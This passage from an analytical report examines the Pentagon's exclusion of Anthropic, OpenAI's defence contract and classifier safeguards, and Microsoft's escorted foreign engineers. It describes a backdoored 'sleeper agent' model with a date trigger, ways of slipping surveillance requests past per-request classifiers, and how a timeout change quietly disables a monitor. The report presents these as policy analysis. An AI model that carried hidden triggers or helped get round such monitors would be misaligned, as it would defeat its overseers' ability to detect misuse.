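Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Congress had assigned challenges under them to different courts. The older, section 3252 of Title 10, dates from 2011. Lawfare, a national security law publication, traces it to a foreign intelligence service's use of a USB drive to get malware onto classified Pentagon networks. Anthropic challenged the designation under that law before Lin in California. The newer, section 4713 of Title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the law blog Notice & Comment describes as rarely used. Challenges under section 4713 go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

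On 25 September the appeals court ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) and Lin's ruling differ as follows:

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest conduct covered | To "otherwise subvert" a system | To "otherwise manipulate" a product |
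| Anthropic's power over Claude | No access to running models, and no sign that it would sabotage later ones | Restrictions built into Claude had stopped government tasks and could do so again |
| Free speech | The government retaliated for public criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | It should have come before the penalties | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
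| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld |

By the time Lin ruled, the government had largely abandoned the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a running model. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future model. Lin answered that the department decided when to deploy each new model and tested it first, and that the government had offered no evidence the tests were inadequate. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

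The remaining reason was a lack of trust, which the department had tied to Anthropic's statements in the press. Lin concluded that the government was punishing the company for its public criticism. Her evidence included Hegseth's post accusing Anthropic of "arrogance", Michael's friendly email after the designation, and the government's later talks with Anthropic about using its new Mythos model in sensitive work. She held that section 3252 is directed at covert sabotage, which does not include openly insisting on contract terms.

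The law also required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures. Lin found only standard phrases asserting that none was available, although the department could have stopped buying Claude. The government replied that ordinary cancellation would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. This is a real difficulty in a long supply chain, because the department may have no contract with a company whose model runs inside someone else's product. But Michael's memorandum had not mentioned this problem, and Lin pointed to existing purchasing rules that restrict contractors' use of barred subcontractors.

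In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer filed a brief supporting the government, but the problem he identifies does not depend on anyone's motives. If software refuses a task in the middle of an operation, the supplier's good intentions do not help the unit using it.

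The D.C. Circuit's judges had shown similar concern since the spring. On 8 April they refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. In the order, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), they described Anthropic as "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during an ongoing conflict. In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

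The majority's decision depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". The 2018 act covers the risk that somebody will sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation, so as to deny, disrupt or manipulate its use. Anthropic argued that the law was aimed at people with hostile intentions. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", which requires no bad motive, and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, gives these definitions in its article *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

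Under those definitions, Anthropic arranges Claude's design when it trains restrictions into the model, and a restriction denies the user a function. The question was therefore "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The majority pointed out that restrictions had stopped Claude from performing government tasks "on more than one occasion", presumably including those at the CDC. It held that the department could reasonably fear similar design choices in the models Anthropic supplied later, even if the company could not change the ones already running.

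Judge Karen Henderson dissented on this reading of the statute. She concluded from the surrounding words and the law's history that Congress was concerned with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She wrote that, under the majority's definition, a contractor able and willing to enforce limits the department considers unreasonable creates "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

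Her objection applies well beyond AI. A drone manufacturer that sets a maximum altitude also designs its product to deny the customer a function, so on the majority's reading it could qualify as a supply-chain risk even if it had told customers about the limit. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though statements in Congress described a different kind of threat. The strongest point in the majority's favour is that the 2018 act refers to "any person", whereas the 2011 law refers to "an adversary".

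The two rulings can therefore both stand, because they interpret different laws. They are harder to reconcile on free speech and fair notice, although Lin was also judging the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. Those measures went much further than the exclusion before the D.C. Circuit. Lin struck them down, while the appeals court left Claude excluded from the Pentagon's own supply chain.

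On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, if necessary before all of its judges. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company argued the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to hear it. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favouring the executive, a small sample for a forecast.

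### Running one model and training the next

Lin and the D.C. Circuit majority were partly answering different questions. Lin was right that Anthropic had no switch, but a company can still influence a model without one, as the majority recognized. Anthropic trains Claude on what it calls a constitution, a set of principles about matters such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy. The D.C. Circuit quoted Amodei's description of this training as giving Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". The training is meant to shape how Claude acts in situations that no written rule covers, and its influence continues on a network that Anthropic can't reach.

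This power is still much weaker than control, because Anthropic has to make all its choices before delivery, without knowing which operations the model will support. It could have trained the next model to refuse a whole class of tasks, but it could not have intervened in a particular strike. A refusal broad enough to cover an operation that nobody had yet planned would probably also appear in the department's tests, and the department could then keep the old model or buy another company's.

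A different contract would not have removed the influence either. An "any lawful use" clause changes what the customer may do but not how the model was trained, so a model could still refuse lawful tasks after its supplier had signed. The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. Lin used this argument to show that accepting the department's terms would not have saved Anthropic. The argument also means that the department needs evidence of how every supplier's model behaves, including those from companies that accepted the clause without complaint.

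Testing before deployment can supply part of that evidence, because it is good at finding open refusals on ordinary tasks. The department can give the old and new models the same several thousand prompts and have its own staff examine every prompt that only the new model refuses. This would reveal most accidental problems like the CDC one, and also catch a supplier that had clumsily added a new restriction.

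Rare improper refusals are harder to catch in testing. If a model completes 3,000 test prompts without one, testers can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. On a network handling 100,000 prompts a day, that could still mean nearly 100 improper refusals daily. The estimate also assumes that the test prompts resemble real ones, and prompts in a new war may be quite different from those testers wrote in peacetime.

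A bad answer can also be harder to detect than a refusal. Anyone can see that a model has declined to translate an intercepted message, but a tester needs to know the language or already have a reliable translation to notice that one sentence was translated slightly wrong.

Deliberate sabotage is the hardest problem to catch by testing, because a saboteur can make the bad behaviour depend on a trigger that testers are unlikely to try. In 2024 a team led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic trained a model to write sound code when its prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Unlike the researchers, who chose the trigger, the Pentagon's testers would have to guess it.

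Lin's finding about testing therefore does not establish that the existing tests would find a hidden trigger. The government had to show why those tests were inadequate, and its failure to produce any evidence was enough to decide the case. Nobody produced evidence that Anthropic had hidden a trigger or planned to, either. The same danger exists with any supplier, and could come from a disgruntled employee or a foreign service tampering with training data as well as from company policy.

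Excluding one company does little about this general risk. The department would learn more by requiring all suppliers to provide, for example, records of how they trained each model and access to the people who trained it. It could also introduce a new model gradually while keeping the old one available, or give important tasks to models from two companies and examine any disagreements. Both models may have the same fault, but a shared secret trigger is less likely.

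### Moving to other models

The Pentagon at first relied on one supplier. Michael told reporters on 10 September that being "solely reliant on one model" had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. He said about 90% of the work on classified systems had already moved to other companies' models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Work on Palantir's Maven system had moved months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported these figures, which come from Michael, who had written the case against Anthropic.

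On that schedule, the change would take about seven months from the day of the break. The department had originally given its components 180 days, which ran out in early September. Seven months is fairly quick for software used across classified networks, but the Pentagon can demand more attention from suppliers than almost any other customer, and it had several capable models to choose from. A regional bank or a state benefits agency would probably find the same change harder.

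Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He gave no measurements, so his remarks show that the replacements were usable but not that they were as accurate or as safe. Another official told Vincent that with Claude at home he could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the GenAI.mil platform, where he could not build agents or connect the AI to his inbox. How the department had integrated its models seems to have mattered more to him than which company made them.

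If the department can replace a supplier within months, that supplier has limited power to impose its views, and ordinary cancellation looks more adequate as a response to the risk. But months can be a long time in a war, and the military depends on the old model until it has switched. Anthropic's lack of access protected the department during this period. The company could not switch Claude off in anger on 27 February, so the department could keep using the model while it prepared to leave. Hegseth was counting on this, since he ordered Anthropic to continue its services for up to six months while calling it a danger to national security.

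Changing models also discards evidence. Tests of Claude are weak evidence of how Grok or ChatGPT will behave, so each integrator has to repeat them and revise the instructions its engineers wrote for Claude. Old incidents also become harder to investigate, because the chief information officer ordered components to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems and networks. If someone asks in 2028 why Claude left a building out of an intelligence summary in 2025, an analyst would want to rerun the original prompt on the original model. The department would have the prompt if it had kept its logs, but it would no longer have the model, though Anthropic might.

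## OpenAI's Pentagon agreement: safeguards and engineers supplied by the vendor

On 27 February 2026, the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified work. Anthropic had handed over Claude and could not see what happened to it afterwards. OpenAI said it would keep running safeguards around its models and send engineers with security clearances to work with the military.

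OpenAI published its account, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the next day. It announced three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The company gave four reasons, besides existing law, to expect these limits to hold: its models run only in the cloud, it operates the safety stack, its cleared staff stay "in the loop", and it can terminate the contract if the department breaks the terms.

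### What the contract prohibits

OpenAI published only part of the contract. The main clause lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", and the exceptions are narrower than the limits OpenAI announced:

| Limit OpenAI announced | What the published contract language prohibits |
|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | "Intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including "deliberate" tracking with purchased data |
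| No directing of autonomous weapons | Independently directing such weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | Taking over decisions for which the same laws and policies require a human's approval |

The limit on weapons therefore depends partly on the department's own policy, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth asking how the department decides what is appropriate. Amodei had already told his staff that Hegseth could change the policy by himself.

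OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen it. The published text only partly supports this. Its testing requirement cites the January 2023 edition of the weapons directive, but its wording on human control has no date. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *All Lawful Use* argues that contract law does not usually fix the meaning of "lawful" on the day of signing.

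The surveillance wording in the table comes from an amendment that OpenAI announced on 2 March, after heavy criticism. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown conceded that the original had left "legitimate questions unanswered", TechRadar reports. The original mentioned only "private information", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026), while the amendment also covers personal data that the military buys from brokers.

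Lawyers object mainly to the words "intentionally" and "deliberately". Laperruque (2026) explains in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* that the government generally describes its collection of Americans' data as incidental. He gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of them were American, the military obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans without setting out to track any of them. The government has also long maintained that "surveillance" covers collecting data but not searching data it already holds. The amendment's mention of the "use" of purchased data suggests that searches count too, but the published text does not define the term.

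OpenAI also said that the agreement excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), which would need a new one. Laperruque calls this a meaningful restriction, but asks whether an intelligence agency could get another part of the department to run a task on its behalf. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI already had a separate $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command when it announced the exclusion. The exclusion doesn't cover Cyber Command because it is a military command, though Paul Nakasone, now on OpenAI's board, once led it and the NSA at the same time.

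### What the cloud restriction prevents

Under a cloud-only arrangement, the military sends requests to the model over a network to a data centre. It does not get a copy to run on a drone or vehicle, which engineers call deployment "at the edge". A weapon that lost its connection could therefore no longer use the model, and OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model that works without a connection.

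Restricting the model to the cloud keeps it off the weapon itself, but would not stop it from choosing the weapon's targets. *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) reports this objection, citing an unnamed source who told The Verge that large cloud systems do much of the identification, tracking and analysis before a strike. The source added that mass surveillance requires the cloud because of the volume of data.

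OpenAI says that running its models in the cloud lets it run and update classifiers, smaller models that check the main model's inputs and outputs. The company says this will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits.

That would require somebody at OpenAI to receive a classifier's alerts and have permission to read them. Anthropic had no such access to the scores from Claude Gov's monitor. OpenAI's announcement does not say who receives its alerts, whether a classifier can block a request or only record it, or whether the department must approve updates. Some of this was apparently undecided. On 4 March Connie LaRossa, OpenAI's US national security policy lead, said the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* reports that OpenAI and the department had set aside three months to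 settle questions including the technical safeguards.

### What a classifier can see

OpenAI has a good argument for running its own safeguards. A filter can block a request even when the user ignores the usage policy. In a post that Glover quotes, Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, wrote that technical controls "are often more reliable than contract clauses anyway".

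In a hypothetical case, an officer at a base near the Mexican border has bought phone location data and wants to know which local residents volunteer at a migrant shelter. He asks the model to list the home addresses of Americans who visit the shelter every week. A classifier trained to detect domestic surveillance should easily flag this request.

Suppose he instead makes three requests over a week. He asks first for a program that finds where each phone spends most nights, then for one that lists the phones that come within 50 metres of a given point, and finally for help matching map coordinates to property records. A logistics office might ask for any of these. He runs the programs on his own computer and gets the same list of names.

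A classifier that examines one request at a time would probably miss this. One that reviews a user's whole history might connect the three requests, but not if he split them among colleagues or wrote the last program himself. It would also have to determine that the phones belonged to Americans, which the data may not show.

Autonomous weapons are harder still, because the forbidden request and the permitted one can be identical. A model might receive ten images of vehicles and a request to rank them by how likely each is to carry a missile launcher. The request could be the same whether an analyst then spends an hour checking the ranking or a program passes the top result straight to a drone.

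Amodei made this argument in a memo to staff that leaked in early March. He called safeguards of OpenAI's kind "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use, but gave no measurements to support the percentages. According to The Decoder, he wrote that a model lacks information about whether a human is involved or whose data it is analysing, and that a user can often get around a refusal by misdescribing the data. His point about missing information is sound, and it applies equally to any classifier Anthropic might run. Amodei had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, and Fortune (2026) reports that he apologised for the memo, which had also annoyed people who sympathised with Anthropic.

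The volume of prompts is a further difficulty. Warren's letter quotes the department as saying that its staff generated "tens of millions of prompts" in five months, probably mostly on unclassified systems. A total of 30 million would be about 200,000 a day. If a classifier wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in a thousand, it would produce about 200 false alarms a day, and someone with a security clearance would have to check them. Raising the threshold for flagging prompts would reduce the false alarms but let more real violations through.

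Classifiers are still worth having. An officer who believes his request is lawful has no reason to disguise it, so a classifier could catch the cases that worry Laperruque most, in which the government has a legal theory for what it is doing. But OpenAI would then be blocking a use the department considers lawful, and the contract allows "all lawful purposes".

### The engineer as helper and observer

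An embedded engineer could supply some of the context a classifier lacks. She might know that the officer's three programs belong to one project because he mentioned it when asking her for help. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the deal, he said the company would send engineers to help "ensure" the models' safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*.

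A contract document dated 27 February emphasises a different purpose, helping government employees set up and use OpenAI's system. OpenAI agrees in it to place engineers within the military, where they "can be deployed to warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations. OpenAI's job advertisement for government engineers has the same emphasis. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which describes the document, is based on more than 400 pages that the news site obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act.

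The two roles conflict. Users show an engineer their unfinished work because she is there to help, and they may stop if they learn that she reports on them. She may also have to report a project she helped build. If the officer asks her for the program that finds where phones spend the night, she might reasonably write it. She might first ask him what it is for, and he might have an innocent answer, such as that the phones belong to soldiers on the base.

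If his answer did not satisfy her, secrecy rules would limit whom she could tell. People with clearances may share classified information only with others who have the right clearance and need the information for their work. OpenAI's cleared safety researchers are the obvious choice, if their access covers that project. Her manager or the company's lawyers might not qualify. Federal law protects employees of defence contractors who report lawbreaking to an inspector general or to Congress, if they handle classified details properly. It is less clear whether the law would protect someone who reported a use that crossed one of OpenAI's limits but that the department considered lawful.

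OpenAI's announcement does not describe a reporting procedure or say whether an engineer has a duty to report or could be removed by a commander. It also does not define "in the loop". The phrase often means that a person approves each action before it happens, but a few researchers could not do that for thousands of requests a day. They more likely review samples, alerts or proposed changes. The contract's "System Oversight" section may answer some of these questions, but the government redacted the whole section.

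Even with a clear procedure, OpenAI's staff would still report to a company that earns money from the work. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warns that industry leaders are gaining influence over the testing and oversight of technology in which they have a financial stake. In prototype agreements signed in 2025, the Pentagon asked four AI companies to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and that independent assessment would serve the public better.

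### The supplier's veto

Hegseth had objected to any supplier holding a veto, so Laperruque asks why the department accepted limits from OpenAI that resembled those it had just refused from Anthropic. It did so partly because OpenAI's contract defers to the law, which the department interprets for itself in the first instance. Mulligan gave another explanation, writing that the department was content for suppliers to build models however they liked and refuse whatever they liked, so long as they did not "try to govern our operational decisions through usage policies".

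This distinction is hard to maintain in practice. A filter that blocks a commander's request interferes with an operation far more directly than a sentence in a policy does. If OpenAI controls the safety stack as it says it does, it may be able to interrupt an operation, which the Pentagon wrongly feared Anthropic could do.

The government's concern is therefore stronger here than it was with Anthropic. Classifiers make mistakes, and an update could block a legitimate task that worked the day before. A unit in combat could not wait for OpenAI to fix the error. The two sides could reduce this risk by having the classifier log suspicious requests instead of blocking them, but then OpenAI could only object afterward.

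Some evidence suggests that the department wanted fewer refusals. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, describes a version of the contract that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and it rejected the language. The Intercept had requested only final documents, and none of those it received was labeled "draft". A government lawyer first confirmed that this version was the one signed, but said hours later that the department needed more time to check.

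The clause may well not be in force. But according to OpenAI, the department proposed it, which is hard to reconcile with Mulligan's statement that the department "was not asking us to modify how our models behave".

OpenAI's last resort is to terminate the contract, which it says it could do if the government violated the terms, though it does not expect this to happen. It would first have to discover the violation, then show that the conduct breached the contract's wording, which is narrower than the announced limits. Terminating would also put a growing business at risk. *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, November 2026) described the company's recruitment of Dan Driscoll as part of a trend towards defence work. The threat to terminate is believable if an abuse is flagrant and proven, but less so if the two sides disagree about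 what "deliberate" means.

### Other suppliers' terms

Elon Musk's xAI agreed to "all lawful purposes" before OpenAI did, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). Google followed in late April on terms that reportedly gave the government more control than OpenAI's did. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), OpenAI alone decides how its safeguards work, whereas Google has to change its safety settings if the government asks.

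Google's contract reportedly says the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It also gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon*. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had opposed the deal, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google has not confirmed the terms, and the report that the contract allows use for "any lawful government purpose" came from one anonymous source, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*.

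On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified networks with eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). Two months later, Warren complained that the department had given Congress almost no details of the contracts. She asked whether all eight companies had the same terms and whether OpenAI's had changed since February.

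Having several suppliers weakens the arguments both for and against a vendor's veto. If OpenAI's classifier wrongly blocks an urgent task, the unit can try another company's model, so the error does less damage. But an officer whose surveillance request OpenAI has rightly blocked can also try another company's model, so OpenAI's limits could keep its own models out of a programme without stopping the programme.

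### The arrangement in late 2026

ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil on 31 August, later than the target reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes months of security testing before the launch. The military version handles sensitive but unclassified work such as planning, logistics and administration. It also offers custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT to which users give their own instructions (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), so ordinary staff can configure the system too. The launch provides little evidence of how OpenAI's safeguards perform on classified networks.

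OpenAI's models also seem to have been used in Maven, Palantir's intelligence and targeting platform. In March Palantir had to replace Claude there and rebuild parts of its software, according to The Star's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). A person familiar with OpenAI's plans said that month that the company was not working with Palantir on defence. But by September Michael was saying that Maven's users preferred ChatGPT to Claude, which implies that at least some of them had used ChatGPT. Palantir is the integrator, and its software assembles the prompts in Maven and controls how the answers are used. OpenAI's classifier might therefore receive a request to compare two images but no information about the decision that depends on the comparison.

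The contract document permits OpenAI to send engineers to combatant commands but does not show how many have gone or what they do there. In March, OpenAI said the department planned to form a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and the department's own policy and operational staff. The group was to discuss new capabilities, privacy and national security. OpenAI did not say that the group would have access to records of use or the power to investigate complaints, and the announced members all came from the companies and the department.

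## Microsoft: subcontracted engineers in the Pentagon's cloud, and a military customer it could not see into

OpenAI promised to send the Pentagon engineers with security clearances. For nearly a decade, Microsoft used engineers without clearances, some of them in China, to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. Senior defence officials say they learned of this from journalists in July 2025. That September, Microsoft cut off services to an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit kept intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud.

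The Pentagon work was ordinary cloud maintenance, such as installing updates and fixing faults, and none of the reporting on it concerns an AI system. But companies run AI models on the same clouds, and the people who maintain the machines can affect the models.

### Typing someone else's commands

Microsoft's cloud is called Azure, and the Pentagon uses it for data that is sensitive but unclassified, including material that directly supports military operations. Anyone handling this data had to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident. Microsoft relied on a global workforce with large operations in India, China and the European Union, so it hired Americans with clearances to enter commands on its foreign engineers' behalf. It called them "digital escorts". ProPublica, the nonprofit newsroom that revealed the arrangement, describes how a typical job went:

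1. Part of the cloud needs attention, and a Microsoft engineer in China files an online ticket to take on the work.
2. An escort in the United States picks up the ticket.
3. The two meet on Microsoft Teams, the company's video-calling software.
4. The engineer briefly describes the job, perhaps an update to a firewall, and sends the escort the commands.
5. The escort copies the commands into the federal system and runs them.

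Microsoft could therefore say that its foreign staff had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems". But the engineer decided what the system would do, and the escort often could not independently judge those decisions. The engineer also learned a lot about how the federal cloud worked, which would be useful to a hacker.

Many of the escorts did not work for Microsoft. Microsoft first recruited them through contacts at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, and later through staffing firms such as Insight Global. In January 2025 Insight Global advertised an escort job starting at $18 an hour. Applicants needed a "secret" clearance, but technical skills were only "highly preferred". One Insight Global escort told ProPublica that a team of about 50 handled hundreds of sessions a month with engineers in China. The escort said, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious,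 but we really can't tell."

Microsoft chose this system largely because of cost. Indy Crowley, the manager who presented it to the government, recalled that Pentagon officials had raised the possibility of hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud directly. He thought this would make the cloud too expensive for the government, and called escorts "the path of least resistance". A former Microsoft employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy told ProPublica that they had opposed using escorts as too risky before the system went into use. Crowley did not recall the discussion.

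### Supervision by someone who knows less

An escort can close a screen full of passwords if one appears, and can refuse to open a customer's file. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said this was mainly what escorts were for. But if somebody ran a script called "fix_servers.sh" that actually did something malicious, he said, the escorts "would have no idea". He thought such a script could do only limited damage, and he saw no extra threat from Microsoft staff in other countries.

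Erickson also said that an escort provides "a recording and a witness". A recording is useful if somebody who understands the commands later reviews it. If an expert checks one session in twenty at random and always recognises an attack, an engineer who attacks once has a 95% chance of escaping notice. An engineer who attacks in twenty sessions has about a 36% chance, so such review works better against repeated spying than against a single act of sabotage.

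Microsoft had other safeguards, including activity logs, automated code reviews and a process called Lockbox, in which an employee in the United States reviews requests. The company declined to explain how Lockbox works. Insight Global said it assessed applicants' technical abilities and trained them. ProPublica did not establish that any escorted engineer had attacked a government system. This is only partly reassuring, because the people watching the engineers were not able to recognise an attack.

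The weakness was foreseeable, because federal guidelines for maintenance in restricted government offices already called for escorts who were both cleared and "technically qualified". An escort can hold a clearance, which is evidence that she can keep secrets and is unlikely to be a spy, without being able to read a script.

An AI model could now explain each script in plain English before the escort runs it, which would probably catch a crude attack. But the escort would be relying on the model instead of the engineer, and would be no better able to check either. If Microsoft supplied the model, the department would also be using a Microsoft product to supervise the company's own staff.

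### What Microsoft told the department

Microsoft has said that it disclosed the escort system and that the government approved it. ProPublica later obtained the security plan that the company submitted in February 2025 to the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the Pentagon's IT agency. Several paragraphs about two-thirds of the way through the 125-page plan describe "Escorted Access". Microsoft wrote that when "non-screened personnel" need access, a screened operator escorts them.

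Microsoft did not mention in the plan that the unscreened people could be foreigners working abroad, that it had operations in China, or that a staffing company might employ the escort. An official reading those paragraphs could reasonably have pictured an American technician whose background check was still pending. John Sherman, the department's chief information officer under President Biden, called it a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor".

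He is partly right, but a customer can ask about a subcontractor in China only if it has reason to suspect there is one. Microsoft could have told the department what it needed to know in one sentence, such as "Engineers in China help maintain this system, and staff of an outside company supervise them." Both facts lay outside the department's view, beyond what Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon, and only Microsoft was in a position to disclose them.

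An outside assessor, Kratos, also checked Microsoft's compliance. The government regards such assessors as independent, but the companies they assess choose and pay them. A former federal official compared the arrangement to a restaurant hiring its own health inspector. Kratos denied that payment influences its findings and said it determines whether a company has documented its security controls accurately. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but never directly to federal officials.

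Parts of the department did receive a warning. In 2024 Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, complained to a Defense Department hotline and to several members of Congress. DISA's inspector general interviewed him and three others under oath, then closed the case in August and referred it to the agency's management. When ProPublica asked about escorts the following year, a DISA spokesman replied, "Literally no one seems to know anything about this."

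### The new rules

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon cloud work within days of ProPublica's report. In August Hegseth announced a "letter of concern" to Microsoft, which is milder than the formal notice that can lead to a contract being terminated. He also ordered an outside audit of the escort programme and an investigation into whether the engineers had, in ProPublica's account, "put anything in the code that we didn't know about".

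In September the department changed its security requirements for cloud suppliers, ProPublica reported. Staff from adversarial countries may no longer work on its systems. Escorts for other foreign engineers "must be technically qualified" in the system or technology involved. Suppliers must also log the identities of the escort and the engineer, the engineer's country of origin, the commands they ran and the settings they changed.

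The skill requirement may be the most demanding of these. Someone able to judge firewall changes one day and database repairs the next would cost far more than $18 an hour, and could probably do much of the work themselves. Escorts will lose most of their cost advantage if the department enforces the rule strictly, but little will change if it accepts a short training course as a qualification.

Congress then put the ban into law. Dudley and Burke (2025), in *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*, report that the law covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and forbids both direct and indirect access. The ban applies even if an American supervises the work, according to GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), a market analysis written before the bill was signed. An earlier proposal, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print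 119–8* (Stefanik, 2025), defined indirect access to include learning about a system's configuration, network design or security controls. Under that definition, an escorted engineer who learned these details would have access even if he never used the system himself.

The ban addresses engineers' nationality but leaves the skill gap between them and their escorts to the department's own rules. Hegseth wrote in July 2025 that engineers from any foreign country should never maintain defence systems, but his department said a month later that escorted foreigners might still be an acceptable risk for some work. The law applies only to the Pentagon. ProPublica found a similar escort system in a Microsoft cloud that the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and other civilian agencies had used, and Microsoft has suggested it would stop using engineers in China there too.

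The law requires Hegseth to brief Congress on the changes by 1 June 2026 and then annually for three years. The briefings must cover security incidents and how well the controls work. At the end of 2025, Dudley and Burke asked the Pentagon about the status of the investigation and the audit, but it did not respond.

### AI systems on the same clouds

In September 2026 Microsoft brought an AI security tool to Azure Government, the platform described in Microsoft's security plan. The tool uses several AI models to help federal agencies find and rank weaknesses in their software (Phillips, 2026, *Codename MDASH comes to Azure Government*). Its results would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, because they may include faults that an agency has not yet fixed. Nothing suggests that foreign engineers maintain the tool, but its users have to trust maintainers they will probably never meet.

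Depending on their access, the people who repair the machines that run a hosted AI model may share the host's power over the model and its records, and could even alter logs that an investigator would later need. Encryption and strict permissions can prevent much of this. The same people could also weaken the safeguards that an AI company runs around its model in the cloud. OpenAI says it runs such safeguards for the Pentagon.

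They could do so without meaning any harm. Suppose a military supply office uses an AI assistant, and a classifier checks each request before the assistant answers. If the classifier takes longer than two seconds, the software lets the request through to avoid a delay. Users complain that the assistant is slow, so an engineer abroad writes a script that cuts the limit to a tenth of a second, and an escort runs it. The assistant speeds up, and she closes the ticket.

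The classifier usually needs half a second, so after the change it checks almost nothing. The AI company receives fewer alerts and may conclude that the office is behaving well. The escort watched the whole change and could describe it accurately, but didn't understand its effect. A technically qualified escort might have asked what happens to a request when the time runs out.

### The Israeli military's phone calls

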